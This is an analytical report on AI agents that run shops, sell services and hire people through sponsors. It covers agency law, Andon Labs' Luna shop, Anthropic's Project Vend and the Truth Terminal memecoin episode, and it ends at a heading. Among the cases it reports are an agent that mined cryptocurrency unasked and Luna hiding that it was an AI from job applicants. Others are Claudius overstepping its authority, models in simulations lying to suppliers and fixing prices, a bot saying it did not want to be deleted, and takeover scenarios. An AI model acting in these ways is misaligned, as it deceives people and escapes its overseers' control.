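# AI agents that run businesses, freelance, and use people as proxies

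## What counts as a gray-zone route

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out multi-step tasks with tools such as a web browser, an email account or a payment card. In an example from *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (Krook, 2026), a chatbot can name the best train from Paris to London, while an agent can book the seat. In the last few years, companies, researchers and hobbyists have let AI agents run shops, look for freelance work and hire people for errands. Nearly all of these agents had a human sponsor who provided the money and was named on the paperwork. The cases interest people who work on AI safety because an AI system starts out with no money and no body, and through ordinary commerce it can earn money and hire people to do physical work.

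Much of the vocabulary comes from the law of agency, which deals with people who act for other people. A principal is the person or organisation on whose behalf an agent or worker acts, and who answers for it. Under the definition in the American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law, Third, Agency* (2006), an influential summary of American agency law, the principal must agree that the agent will act on its behalf and under its control, and the agent must agree to do so. A human agent also owes the principal loyalty, and must act only for the principal's benefit while the relationship lasts. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) points out that software cannot give the consent required of an agent. The legal terms therefore fit AI agents by analogy at best, since an AI agent has a principal only in the sense that somebody set it to work and answers for it.

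A human proxy is a person who acts for an AI agent, paid or unpaid, knowingly or not. Krook calls such people "taskers" and compares the unknowing ones to "innocent agents" in criminal law. In an old English case, a husband poisoned an apple and gave it to his wife, who passed it to their child. The court convicted the husband of murder, but not the wife. A courier whom an AI agent hires for one step of a crime might be in the wife's position, but there may be nobody a court can convict as it did the husband.

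### The same sale, three ways

Suppose a translator in Lisbon gives an AI agent access to her account on a freelance website and tells it to sell translations of product manuals. The agent finds clients, quotes prices and delivers the files, and the fees go to her bank account. This is sanctioned delegation, meaning work an agent does within the limits authorised by its principal, the person it acts for. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) describes such an agent as a way for the principal to exercise an entitlement she already has. The translator may sell translations, so she may have software sell them for her if the website's rules allow it.

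The agent could instead sell the same manuals to the same clients at the same price, but keep the fees in the account and spend them on something nobody approved, such as server time for a second copy of itself, as in the "rogue replication" scenario that some safety researchers study. This would be a gray-zone route, meaning a way to get money or help that looks lawful from outside, though no accountable principal authorised the purpose, or those dealing with the agent do not know what it is.

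Finally, the agent might sell its translations through an account under a stranger's stolen identity. That is a crime regardless of what the fees pay for or how good the translations are.

A client in Hamburg who needs a dishwasher manual in Portuguese could not tell which of these sellers she had hired. She would get a file, an invoice and perhaps a follow-up message from any of them. The sales differ in authorisation, disclosure and purpose, and she sees little or nothing of these.

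It is often hard to tell whether an agent is authorised. Under the Restatement, an agent has actual authority when it reasonably believes, from what the principal has communicated, that the principal wishes it to act. Instructions to software tend to be short and leave much unstated. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2025) repeats the example of an agent that is told to order supplies for a Japanese cheesecake and buys a ticket to Japan. Krook imagines a user who types "make me lots of money" and returns weeks later to find a working pyramid scheme, with hired people holding its meetings. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) distinguishes ownership, which ties an agent to the human responsible for it, from delegation, which gives the agent a temporary right to act that the owner can revoke. The Lisbon agent still has an owner when it keeps the fees, but it has no delegation to keep them.

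A human assistant who kept the fees would be in breach of duty to the translator and quite possibly guilty of theft. "Gray" therefore describes how the conduct looks and who answers for it, and does not mean that the conduct is lawful. With an AI agent, there may be no one to hold liable. Krook considers who could be liable for a crime that an agent commits on its own initiative. The user and the developer did not intend it, the software has no legal personhood and so cannot be guilty, and the hired workers are liable only if they knew. Lawyers and philosophers call this a responsibility gap. The problem is not purely hypothetical. Krook reports that an agent Alibaba was training began to mine cryptocurrency, although its task prompts had not asked for this. That agent had no customers, but it was seeking resources for a purpose nobody had set.

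A route can also fall into the gray zone because clients don't know they are dealing with an AI agent. If the translator's clients believe that she does the work herself, this includes even the version in which she collects every fee. Counting such cases makes the category very wide, and most of those that qualify on this ground alone are probably harmless. Commerce has long had hidden parties, and the law has a rule for them. The casebook chapter *Undisclosed Principal* (2025) explains that if the other side does not know an agent is acting for somebody else, the agent is liable on the contract, because the other side thought the agent was the party it was dealing with. The rule works because a human agent can pay damages. Since an AI agent can't, a client who discovers that there is no person behind the account has lost the protection the rule was meant to give.

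In the Lisbon case, the client could probably still hold the translator responsible. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South et al., 2025) explains that, under the doctrine of apparent authority, a principal can be responsible for an agent's acts if a third party reasonably believes the agent has permission for them, even if it doesn't. This is good for clients, but it also gives them little reason to ask questions.

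Purpose is the hardest of the three for an outsider to see, because income looks the same whatever it is for. A front business trades normally while hiding who controls it or what its income is for. If the Lisbon agent kept producing good translations so that the account still looked like hers, it would be running a small front business.

### What an agent has to borrow

An agent can get money or help through commerce by running a business, selling services, or paying or persuading people to act for it. Each route depends on things that people and institutions must provide.

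| Route | Legal identity | Way to hold money | Willing people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running a business | An owner who can sign a lease, hold permits and pay tax | A business bank account and card payments | Customers and suppliers, often staff |
| Selling services | An account in good standing on a platform, or a contract with a client | An account that can receive fees | Clients |
| Paying people | An account that can post jobs | A funded card, account balance or cryptocurrency wallet | Workers |
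| Persuading people | Often no more than an email or social media account | None | People who will act without pay |

Persuasion stands out for how little it asks, though it also gives the agent no hold over the people it persuades.

An identity check is a bank or platform's requirement that applicants prove who they are before it opens an account. Banks call this "know your customer". A bank typically asks for a passport or similar document and evidence that it belongs to the applicant. It also asks companies for the names of the people who own and control them. An AI agent has no passport, so any bank account it uses is in the name of a person or company, and it matters a great deal whose name that is and whether they agreed. Cryptocurrency is a partial exception because a program can hold a wallet without showing a document, but most exchanges that convert cryptocurrency into ordinary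 money also run identity checks.

Gig platforms such as Upwork, Fiverr and TaskRabbit are websites that match workers with short jobs and handle payment. Most use some form of escrow, in which the client pays at the start and the platform holds the money until the job is done. This lets strangers do business while knowing little about each other, so a client who wouldn't wire money to an unknown translator might still hire one through a platform. The same arrangement suits AI agents that buy or sell work.

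A programmatic channel gives access to a website through a software interface instead of a browser. The usual form is an API, a set of commands that one program can send to another; a newer one is the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting AI agents to outside tools. RentAHuman, a site on which AI agents hire people, offers both. According to *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026), an agent there can search for workers, post a job, accept an applicant, review the evidence that the job is done and release the payment from escrow. Traffic through such channels is weak evidence of automation. Mehta and Deshkumar note in *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (2026) that a person can post on the site through an API, and an agent using an ordinary browser looks like a person. The site's labels marked almost every poster as human, including those that posted through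 software, so workers could not tell whether a person or an agent had hired them.

An agent can combine these routes. It can use fees from translations to pay people to run errands, and the people it hires can supply what it lacks, including physical presence and access that depends on having an identity. In *Governing AI Agents* (2025), Kolt raises the open questions of whether AI agents should be free to appoint human helpers at all, and whether such helpers should report only to the agent or also to the human above it. Krook observes that a user has to give an agent a credit card or login details before it can hire through Fiverr or Upwork.

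### Adoption and thresholds

How worrying this is while few agents are trading depends on how the risk grows. An adoption-proportional risk grows with how widely AI is used, while a threshold-triggered risk appears once a capability exists somewhere, even if few people use it. Safety policies at AI companies rely heavily on thresholds. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) defines a capability threshold as a level at which access to a model would significantly enhance someone's ability to cause severe harm, compared with existing tools. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) discusses adoption-proportional risks, which it calls diffusion effects. These include a flaw that appears everywhere because everybody uses the same model and a failure that cascades through markets full of interacting agents, neither of which would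 be predicted by tests on a single model.

Suppose each deployed agent has a 1 in 100,000 chance per year of starting to trade for its own purposes. Among a thousand agents, the chance of at least one case in a year is about 1 percent. Among a million, it is close to certain, and the expected number of cases is ten. If each case does a small, fixed amount of harm, the total grows in proportion to the number of agents, with no sudden jump. If one success is enough for serious harm, because that agent can earn money, copy itself and keep operating, it is more important to monitor whether any agent has the skill to do this. Wider adoption then mostly makes the first success happen sooner.

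The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan take the adoption-proportional side. In their 2025 essay *AGI is not a milestone*, they argue that no capability threshold will bring sudden impacts. They rely mainly on a distinction between capability, the capacity to solve a specified task, and power, the ability to change the environment. They count giving directions to humans and ordering materials as power, and they hold that an AI system has as much power as people design its surroundings to allow.

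A gray-zone route would leave out the break-in that begins a scenario in Holden Karnofsky's *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022). The essay assumes AI systems with roughly human skills that have turned against humanity, and an appendix, which Karnofsky calls speculative, considers a world that has kept such systems rare. Even there, he thinks, one AI could break into enough servers to copy itself, recruit a few human allies and start making money. From outside, this might look like some people renting computers to trade in financial markets. He thinks rarity makes things worse because it leaves computing power unused, which he describes, in a phrase from the researcher Carl Shulman, as "dry tinder everywhere, waiting for sparks".

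*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025), a reply to Kapoor and Narayanan's earlier work by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, gives another reason not to rely on slow adoption. The group argues that the most aggressive adopters set the pace, so the caution of hospitals and courts is little guide to how quickly AI will spread. This seems at least partly right for commercial routes, because a single careless owner can give an agent an account and a payment card.

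The disagreement is over whether people actually decide how much power AI agents get. An agent can direct humans without anyone adopting a policy that allows it. A wholesaler accepts an order and a courier accepts a job, each for ordinary reasons, and the agent ends up with goods on a shelf. That counts against Kapoor and Narayanan. In their favour, somebody still has to lend the agent its first identity and money. If agents can regularly get both without a sponsor, the threshold description fits. If they can't, or can only do so where businesses have already adapted to dealing with software, the risk follows adoption.

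"Adoption" here can mean how widely a particular system is deployed or how common AI agents are in general. A shop run by an agent may be the only one of its kind and still depend on suppliers who are used to automated email. General adoption also creates new openings. *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* (2025) cites Clawgig and Clawlancer, marketplaces for AI agents, where an agent doesn't need to pass as a person. And where automated sellers are common, one more attracts no attention. But general adoption could also make some agents easier to notice. South and colleagues propose credentials that would let a third party automatically confirm that an agent acts for a named principal. If these became normal, an agent without one would stand out far more than it does now.

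### What to ask of each case

Accounts of AI agents in business tend to mix what the agent did with what people did for it. Five questions help separate the two.

- Who supplied the identity and the capital? If a company signed the lease and funded the account, the case is evidence about what an agent does with a sponsor and very weak evidence about what it could do alone.
- What did the agent decide? Choosing stock and prices differs from writing messages for a person who makes the choices. Mehta and Deshkumar distinguish a human who automates abuse from an agent that goes beyond what its principal approved, and admit that their data cannot rule out a human behind the apparent agents.
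- What did it earn? Sales are not profit, and gifts or a rising token price are not payment for work. The bill for computing belongs in the sum, as does any human labour that the sponsor gave for free.
- Who knew it was an AI? The owner may know when the customers do not, and a hired worker may know less than either, like the TaskRabbit worker whom GPT-4 enlisted to solve a CAPTCHA in a 2023 test.
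- Who noticed, and how? A bank, a platform, a customer or a journalist might, each from different evidence. Where the sponsor announced the experiment, nobody had to detect anything, and the case says little about whether anyone would have.

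## Andon Market: a shop run by an AI agent

Andon Market is a small shop on Union Street in San Francisco that sells books, candles, board games and printed mugs. An AI agent called Luna has managed it since April 2026 for Andon Labs, a start-up that tests how AI systems behave when they run businesses. The shop is a much fuller trial than its predecessor, an office fridge, because it has a lease, a card reader and human staff.

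### Project Vend

In spring 2025 Anthropic let its model Claude Sonnet 3.7, nicknamed Claudius, run a shop in its San Francisco office for about a month. According to Anthropic's *Project Vend*, the shop consisted of a small refrigerator, some baskets and an iPad for self-checkout. Claudius chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers, who were Anthropic employees, over the workplace chat service Slack. It was instructed to make a profit and warned that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. It could also search the web, keep notes and write emails, though its emails stayed within the experiment. Andon Labs acted as the wholesaler without telling Claudius, and its staff restocked the fridge for an hourly fee.

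The shop lost money. Anthropic charts the balance but does not state the opening or closing sum in its text. The steepest fall came after an employee asked for a tungsten cube as a joke and others joined in. Claudius quoted prices for metal cubes without looking up what they cost. When a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of Irn-Bru, a Scottish soft drink that sells online for $15, the agent promised only to keep the request in mind. For a time it told customers to pay into an account that did not exist. Employees also talked it into many discount codes. When somebody pointed out that nearly all its customers qualified for the employee discount, it announced an end to the codes but brought them back within days.

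On 31 March, Claudius invented a conversation with a nonexistent Andon Labs employee. It later claimed to have signed a contract in person at the home address of the Simpsons, the cartoon family, and told customers it would deliver their orders wearing a blue blazer. Anthropic does not know what triggered this.

A second instalment of Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) appeared in December. The agent, Claudius, had moved to newer models, Claude Sonnet 4.0 and then 4.5, and the business had added machines in New York and London. Claudius could now see what each item had cost, check prices in a web browser and collect payment before ordering. It still could not pay for anything itself, because Anthropic wanted a person to approve each purchase. Weeks with a negative profit margin became rare.

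Anthropic attributes much of the improvement to procedure. Its staff prompted Claudius to look up costs and delivery times before answering a request, which raised its prices and made its promises more realistic. A second agent, named Seymour Cash and given the role of chief executive, helped less. Discounts fell by about 80 percent after it arrived, but it tripled the number of refunds and approved about eight times as many requests for lenient treatment of customers as it refused. Because Anthropic changed the models, tools and instructions over the same months, it is unclear from its account how much of the improvement came from better models and how much from people's changes to the rest of the setup.

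Two incidents in the second phase concern authorisation. After an employee reported shoplifting, Claudius decided on its own initiative to try to hire that employee as a security officer at $10 an hour, which is below California's minimum wage. It had no authority to employ anyone, and it dropped the idea when a colleague said so. Claudius was also ready, with Cash's approval, to sign a contract proposed by a customer that fixed the price of onions for January. American law has banned such contracts since 1958. Claudius wasn't trying to get around its owners in either case, and both times an employee who happened to be reading the chat intervened.

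The customers at Anthropic were colleagues playing a game, and most of Andon Labs' other early customers also worked in or close to the AI industry. By August 2025, the company had placed seven vending machines in such offices, according to its *Safety Report August 2025* (2025). The Wall Street Journal's newsroom was a harder test. Journalists there persuaded the agent to give away its snacks and even a PlayStation 5, Il Sole 24 Ore recounts.

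### What Luna did and what people did

Andon Labs' founders, Lukas Petersson and Axel Backlund, signed a three-year lease for Andon Market at $7,500 a month, put $100,000 into an account and told Luna to make a profit. These terms come from Spider's Web's *Jedyny taki sklep na świecie. Żabka Nano przy tym się chowa* (2026), a Polish article that draws on the New York Times. Stan's *The AI store manager fired its first human* (2026) reports that Luna runs on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and uses email, a phone line, security cameras and a company card. TechFeed, a Japanese news site, names the later Claude Opus 4.8 instead, so Andon Labs may have switched models.

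Luna used these tools to do much of the work of opening a shop. According to NBC News, it researched the neighbourhood, decided what to sell, haggled with suppliers and bought an internet connection from AT&T. It also found painters on Yelp, instructed them by phone, paid them and left a review, according to bzh.life's *У Сан-Франциско запрацював магазин, яким керує штучний інтелект*, which draws on Bloomberg's reporting. *On Running a Real Business*, a post in Luna's voice, says that within 13 days of opening it had arranged to sell local artists' work on consignment and started a book club.

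Luna also advertised for staff, interviewed applicants by phone and chose whom to hire. It did not always tell applicants that it was an AI. bzh.life reports that when one applicant remarked that they couldn't see the interviewer's face because the camera was off, Luna replied that it was an AI and had no face. daily.dev's *We gave an AI a 3 year retail lease in SF*, a summary of Andon Labs' launch post, says that Luna did not disclose that it was an AI when it judged that doing so would hurt its chances of hiring. This part of the case comes closest to a gray-zone route as defined earlier. Andon Labs had authorised the hiring, but some applicants did not know they were talking to an AI, and Luna had a commercial reason not to tell them.

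Luna showed poor judgement about goods. Staff complained of a constant supply of candles. According to Spider's Web, Luna ordered 1,000 disposable toilet seat covers for the staff bathroom and then put them on sale in the shop. Errors in the rota closed the shop for several days. The Hustle's *What happens when your AI boss is kinda dumb?* also reports misprinted mugs and $700 worth of prints of Luna's own art. The shop had no price tags, so customers had to pick up a telephone and ask Luna for prices. Luna gave the price of a mug as $28. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) reports that when a reporter from the local news site SFGate tried to buy an Olipop soda in September, Luna answered that the shop did not sell lollipops.

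People did the following:

- Andon Labs owned the shop, signed the lease and obtained the permits.
- Andon Labs employed the staff. Fortune (2026) reports that Luna hired two full-time workers, both of whom have guaranteed pay and the usual legal protections. If Luna cancels a shift, people at the lab sort out the pay.
- The lab capped Luna's spending at about $100,000.
- A lab employee, Leah Stamm, served as Luna's main human contact during the set-up. Luna booked the internet installation for 8 a.m. and only afterwards asked whether she could be there.
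- The lab stepped in several times when Luna failed to follow employment law, according to the German trade site etailment, which cites Spiegel Online.
- The clerks opened the shop, stocked the shelves, watched for theft and talked to customers.

Accounts differ on how much this leaves for Luna. Petersson told NBC News that the agent has full financial autonomy up to the cap. SFGate's reporter thought that people had to rubber-stamp whatever it decided. Felix, one of the clerks, told the magazine IEEE Spectrum that it was almost as if he ran the store and "there's an AI that has a checklist". He sometimes ignores Luna's instructions, for instance when it tells him to go to the back, which would leave the sales floor empty. Luna has also repeatedly asked him to remove an electrical cover that it mistook for a loose coaster.

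The stock is some evidence for Petersson's account. A person vetting each order would probably have rejected the toilet seat covers, and almost certainly the fifth or sixth kind of candle. Luna seems to have had a fair amount of freedom over purchases but much less over staff, where a mistake could hurt someone and expose the lab to a legal claim.

### The dismissal

In mid-August Andon Labs announced that Luna had decided to dismiss an employee, which the company believed was the first time an AI boss had done so. The worker had been late for 17 of 23 shifts and, TechFeed reports, once opened the shop 68 minutes late when working alone. Other complaints included buying snacks on the company card against Luna's instructions.

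Before hiring anyone, Luna wrote a staff handbook that called for a formal warning after three unexcused late arrivals within 30 days, and dismissal if more followed. An agent that runs for months produces far more text than a model can take in at once, so it has to store notes and look them up later. Luna did not look up the handbook, and it recorded only 6 of the 17 late arrivals.

The lab eventually asked Luna to search its memory for its own rules and then judge whether the worker was still a good fit. According to Stan, Luna recommended parting ways, and people at the lab reviewed the recommendation and carried it out. Pirate Wires (2026), whose reporter visited the shop, also reports that a person held the conversation, as Luna had advised. Barmann (2026), in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human*, writes that Luna itself took the worker through the process.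 It is more likely that a person did, since several reports describe it that way and the lab handles staff matters itself.

Whether Luna made the decision depends on how hard the lab pushed. Andon Labs conceded in its post that "we had to remind her to act", as quoted in The Star's *A real-life Terminator* (2026). According to LobsterBlog, a newsletter that draws on a report in TIME, Luna first recommended a formal warning and supported dismissal only after a manager at the lab asked a leading question. If that is right, Luna did little more than the paperwork for a person's decision. Even on the lab's milder account, the lateness would probably have continued without the reminder.

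Petersson said, "We saw that a human boss would probably fire them much sooner." The remaining employee who spoke to Pirate Wires called his job the easiest he had ever had and his supervisor "a damn near non-entity". Luna then quickly recommended a replacement who had missed the first interview.

The earlier worry about a responsibility gap does not arise here, because the worker's employer was Andon Labs, a company with an address and a bank account. The worker could have brought a claim against it whether the idea for the dismissal came from a person or the AI agent.

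### Where the money went

Luna expected to turn a profit within three months, which the founders thought unlikely, according to KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco*. It put the break-even point at about $500 a day. bzh.life reports a loss of about $13,000 in the first weeks, while Sources' *What happens when AI runs a store* gives $13,000 as the amount Luna had spent, which would not equal the loss once the shop had sales.

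The same kind of confusion probably explains the largest disagreement in the later figures. The Hustle has Andon Market "down $62k" after four months, which would leave $38,000 of the original $100,000. But LobsterBlog, again from TIME, gives the balance after five months as $61,186, and both etailment and SFGate put it at roughly $60,000 in September. If all of these were true, the shop would have gained more than $20,000 in about a month, when its revenue over the whole five months was only about $20,000. The Hustle most likely mistook a balance of $62,000 for a loss of $62,000, when the account had fallen by a little under $40,000.

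That is still not the shop's loss, because not all the costs were paid from the account. etailment reports that the AI models alone cost about $20,000 over the period, which Andon Labs has to pay to Anthropic. SFGate reports that revenue lags far behind the cost of the models, which is inconsistent with both being about $20,000. Screens in the shop show its sales to the dollar, so the cost of the models is probably the less certain figure.

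etailment does not say whether rent and wages come out of the $100,000, but Andon Labs probably paid a substantial part of one or both from other funds, unless the clerks worked very few hours. If the shop's $20,000 in revenue went into the account, the $40,000 fall in the balance means that about $60,000 left the account in five months. Rent for that period was $37,500. Spider's Web gives the clerks' pay as $22 to $24 an hour, without health insurance. Two full-time clerks at the lower rate would have cost about $37,000, bringing rent and wages to about $74,500. Even at half those hours, only about $4,000 would have been left for stock, the painters, the mural and everything else Luna bought. If the revenue went elsewhere, only about $40,000 left the account, which would have covered even less of these costs.

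A rough set of accounts that includes everything looks like this:

| April to early September 2026 | Estimate | How the figure arises |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $20,000 | Reported by etailment |
| Rent | $37,500 | Five months at $7,500 |
| Wages | $37,000 | Two clerks, 40 hours a week for 21 weeks at $22 an hour |
| AI models | $20,000 | Reported by etailment |
| Loss before stock and other costs | $74,500 | Costs less revenue |

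The wage figure is the least certain, since the employee who spoke to Pirate Wires works part-time. But the table leaves out the goods, the fit-out and the hours Andon Labs' own people spent on the shop, so the true loss may well be larger. Revenue of $20,000 over about 150 days is about $133 a day, around a quarter of what Luna had said it needed.

Ordinary bad retailing is part of the explanation. Luna asked $48 for Richard Rhodes's *The Making of the Atomic Bomb*, which normally sells for $25. Much of its stock came from Amazon, where customers could have bought it themselves. When IEEE Spectrum spoke to Felix an hour into his shift, he had seen two customers. Both took free pins and stickers, but neither had bought anything.

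### The café and the simulations

Andon Labs opened a café in Stockholm in spring 2026, run by another agent, Mona. According to Fortune, Mona recruited a barista much as Luna had recruited clerks, from the advertisement to the job offer. Its mistakes also resembled Luna's. As Willison relates in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (2026), Mona ordered 120 eggs for a café without a stove, and suggested cooking them in the high-speed oven until the staff pointed out that they would probably explode. When fresh tomatoes kept spoiling, it bought 22.5 kilograms of canned ones for the fresh sandwiches. The baristas put such purchases on a shelf that customers could see and called it the "Hall of Shame".

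The café is also struggling to make a profit, The Hustle reports. Two shops run by the same lab are a small sample, but their agents made similar errors, which suggests the problems are not specific to San Francisco or to gift shops. Both agents could write to suppliers, but neither reliably knew what the room receiving the goods was like, and people on site made up for that.

Models have sometimes behaved worse in the lab's simulated tests. In Vending-Bench, which Andon Labs devised before it placed any real machines, a model runs a simulated vending business over a long period to test whether it stays coherent and makes money. In some of these simulations, models have lied to suppliers or fixed prices with competitors. No real suppliers are harmed, and a model may behave differently when it has reason to think the customers are imaginary. But the lab can run many more trials in simulation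 than in a shop.

Petersson told reporters that ruthless models were more profitable in the lab's tests, and he fears that developers increasingly train models to pursue goals this way. If that is right, Luna's leniency with staff and its poor results might both come from a lack of ruthlessness, and a more profitable Luna would be a harsher employer.

Project Vend partly supports him. Anthropic suspects that many of the agents' troubles came from being trained to be helpful, which led them to do business like "a friend who just wants to be nice". But the project's second phase cut losses by making costs visible, requiring payment in advance and adding a rule to check prices before quoting them. An honest shopkeeper would use all of these, and no lying or price-fixing was reported. The word "ruthless" also covers both refusing a discount and deceiving a supplier, which are very different.

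A comparison between models can't by itself separate the effect of dishonesty from that of skill. The models that lied may also have been better at stocking and pricing, and might have earned as much without lying. Testing this would require running the same model with and without the option of deceiving people and comparing the profits. So far, there is decent evidence that too much generosity costs an AI shopkeeper money, but rather weaker evidence that misconduct increases its profits.

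### Taking the sponsor away

An agent with Luna's abilities that tried to open the same shop with nobody behind it would first struggle to get a lease. Three years at $7,500 a month comes to $270,000, nearly three times Luna's budget, so the landlord was relying on Andon Labs for most of the money. The agent also couldn't get the permits, employment contracts or bank account unless it found a human willing to be the owner or, if the law allows it, a company that no human owned.

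By the estimates above, the shop loses about $15,000 a month before it buys any stock. Without a sponsor to cover part of the bills, $100,000 would last less than seven months. An unsponsored agent would also have nobody at the lab to notice that it was ignoring its own handbook or breaking employment law. Some of these failings would be expensive, and an aggrieved worker or unpaid supplier would be likely to ask who owns the shop.

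A shop that kept its AI manager secret would also lose the publicity. According to Luna's own post, some customers came because they were curious about the AI. In return, the shop would have an ordinary till, where a clerk can sell a soda without a telephone call. Neither effect would change the outcome much, because the shop has so little revenue.

Andon Market is therefore fairly good evidence that an agent of mid-2026 could not support itself by running a shop like this one, but it is weaker evidence about other businesses. Andon Labs chose a boutique on an expensive street because it wanted to study an AI that manages people, and an agent looking for income would have little reason to do the same. An agent selling freelance work, for example, pays no rent. Some front businesses also don't need to make a profit. An owner who mainly wants a respectable-looking address and bank account might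 accept the losses. In its first report, Anthropic similarly warns that criminals could use AI managers to finance their activities, and that more capable AI systems may one day have their own reasons to gather resources without oversight.

The behaviour of the people Luna dealt with is what carries over best to other cases. Painters took instructions from it over the phone, AT&T sent a router, artists left their work on consignment and strangers applied to work for it. Few of them had to change how they did business, and they treated Luna like any customer or employer who got in touch by phone or email and paid on time. This suggests that an agent with a working payment card and a company name could trade without waiting for the rest of the economy to adapt to AI.

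The case provides much less evidence about detecting AI-run businesses, because Andon Labs announced the experiment, let reporters in and published its own account of the dismissal. The job interviews came closest to a test, and at least one applicant learned that the interviewer was an AI only after mentioning that no face was visible.

In September 2026 Andon Labs began offering the system behind its shops to others. The product, Pion, gives agents email, a phone, a browser and access to banking so that they can run a company for its owner. It is currently a research preview with a waiting list. Each business on Pion should have an owner who answers for it, as Andon Market does. But although Andon Labs is a research company that studies its agents' logs, an employee was late 17 times before anybody asked Luna to look up the rules. An owner who signs up to stop thinking about the business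 will probably check on its agent less often than Andon Labs does.

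## Truth Terminal and the company without owners

Andon Market has a company behind it that signed the lease and employs the staff. A person held the money of Truth Terminal, an AI chatbot that posts on the social network X, but in October 2024 many X users came to believe that it had grown rich with nobody behind it. The story raises the question of whether software could control property without a human owner, which lawyers had been arguing about for years.

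### A chatbot, a grant and a memecoin

Truth Terminal's maker, Andy Ayrey, is a website design consultant, according to DL News' *Marc Andreessen distances himself from obscene memecoin GOAT after $300m surge*. He had earlier set up Infinite Backrooms, a site where two copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus talk to each other endlessly. The copies made up a mock religion around "goatse", an obscene picture from the early web. Ayrey wrote a paper about this and shared it with Truth Terminal, which he had built on one of Meta's open Llama models. The bot then posted about the subject on X for months.

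On 8 July 2024 the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen posted "FREE @truth_terminal" and then negotiated with the bot in public. Daily Dot reports that the bot's posts requested a better processor, $10,000 to $15,000 for further training, $20,000 to $30,000 for "financial security" and a stipend for its creator, Ayrey. Andreessen agreed and sent about 0.866 bitcoin, then worth some $50,000. The wallet address the bot had posted for the money ended with the stray word "reflections". Moneycessity, in *This AI Just Changed Investing Forever*, quotes Ayrey admitting that he had to remove the word.

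In October a stranger issued a cryptocurrency called Goatseus Maximus, or GOAT, and tagged Truth Terminal in a post about it. GOAT is a memecoin, a token based on a joke and worth only what others will pay for it. The bot endorsed it. Traders persuaded the bot to share a second wallet address and sent nearly two million GOAT there, according to Blockworks' *GOAT is no longer Truth Terminal's largest holding* (2024).

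GOAT's price rose sharply after an X account that posts warnings about AI wrote that Andreessen had sent an AI agent money "to help it escape into the wild", and that the agent had now spawned a cryptocurrency worth $150 million. Many readers took this to mean that the bot had created GOAT. By the time Ayrey said that the bot "didn't actually make it", the token had doubled in a day.

The bot only wrote posts: jokes about goatse, a list of things it could use money for, and an endorsement. Other people issued the token, bought it and gave some away. The bot did even less for a later token, SCOOP. Fans searched the old conversations between the two Claudes and found an outline for a memecoin that would give the speaker half the supply. They issued the coin and sent that half to Truth Terminal's wallet.

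### What the holdings were worth

| Date | Holding | Value at the market price |
|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | 0.866 bitcoin from Andreessen | About $50,000 |
| Mid-October 2024 | Everything in the bot's public wallet | More than $500,000 |
| Late October 2024 | Nearly 2 million GOAT | About $1.5 million |
| Late October 2024 | SCOOP | $7 million, then $4.4 million later the same day |
| 23 January 2025 | Fartcoin, another memecoin, after a large sale | $7.41 million |

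The second figure comes from Blockworks' *An absurdist AI bot sparked a viral memecoin*. The third is an estimate based on the token's total market value, which had passed $800 million, and its supply of roughly a billion tokens. For the last figure, CryptoRank lists the holding as more than 5.1 billion Fartcoin at $1.45 each. That would be worth over $7 billion, so the number of tokens must have been 5.1 million.

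None of these sums is cash. By late October the wallet held more than 300 kinds of token, most of them worthless, because people promoting a coin would send some to the address as advertising. A holder who tried to sell millions of dollars' worth of a memecoin at once would probably drive the price down before finishing. To avoid this, Ayrey sold 15 million Fartcoin privately in January 2025 to a buyer who was supposed to keep them for the long term. Jakobson reports in *Truth Terminal Founder Sells its Fartcoin Holdings to Secure AI's Future* that the tokens were to be "held responsibly". At $1.45 each they were worth nearly $22 million on paper, though a buyer who accepts such a condition presumably wants a discount.

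Whether any of this was income is also debatable. Andreessen described his $50,000 as an unconditional research grant to the bot and its creator. The token gifts were closer to payment for work, since the senders plainly hoped for an endorsement, which is a service. But nobody had a contract, and the bot could not have charged a second customer the same price.

### Who was in control

Accounts of who wrote the posts conflict. Horowitz and Andreessen (2024), in *Truth Terminal*, present the bot as autonomous, and IQ.wiki's *Truth Terminal* says the bot manages its X account without human involvement. Ayrey has said that the bot writes all its own posts, that he monitors them in case he has to stop it from "saying something racist", and that he had deleted only two, both of which showed the original picture. In an interview with Agnew, in *Andy Ayrey on Truth Terminal, Agentic AI, and Data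 Commons*, he described a bigger role, in which he selects among the model's branching continuations of a text and steers towards whatever is new. If the posts were made this way, Ayrey at least partly chose which of the model's words to pursue.

On 21 October GOAT fell by nearly 60 percent, to $0.21, after a spelling mistake in one of the bot's posts, according to The Defiant's *Human-like Typo By AI Millionaire Nukes Token*. Some traders apparently took the mistake as a sign that a human had written the post. Ayrey replied that the model's spelling gets worse the longer it reads X, because it imitates what it has read. His explanation is plausible, and a typo isn't good evidence of either a human or an AI author.

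There is much less doubt about who controlled the money. Ayrey confirmed that he had created the bitcoin wallet, and later that he controlled the wallet holding the tokens. In October 2024 the bot could not sign transactions, so it could not have spent any of the money itself. Protos' *Marc Andreessen gave an AI agent $50,000 of bitcoin* (2024) adds that Ayrey could change the bot's code or shut it down at any time, and concludes that Andreessen had in effect given the money to a man. It also points out that a person in Ayrey's position has legal duties, such as truth in advertising. Ayrey disclosed that he held 1.25 million GOAT himself, worth about $490,000 at the time. He said he had not traded any of it, but he stood to gain from what the bot posted.

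All these transactions took place on public blockchains, where anyone can look them up. The Daily Dot noted that somebody had moved most of Andreessen's bitcoin through a series of other wallets soon after it arrived. An observer could trace the coins between addresses but couldn't tell whether a person or a program had sent them; that information came from Ayrey's own statements.

Ayrey told Agnew that the model had persuaded him, "through the sheer force of its humor and stickiness", to take actions on its behalf. When he first switched it on, it told him that it did not want to be deleted. By this account, he was the bot's principal and sometimes its human proxy. It is hard to know how much weight to give that, since he also had his own reasons to keep such a successful experiment going.

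### Agents that have to pay their own bills

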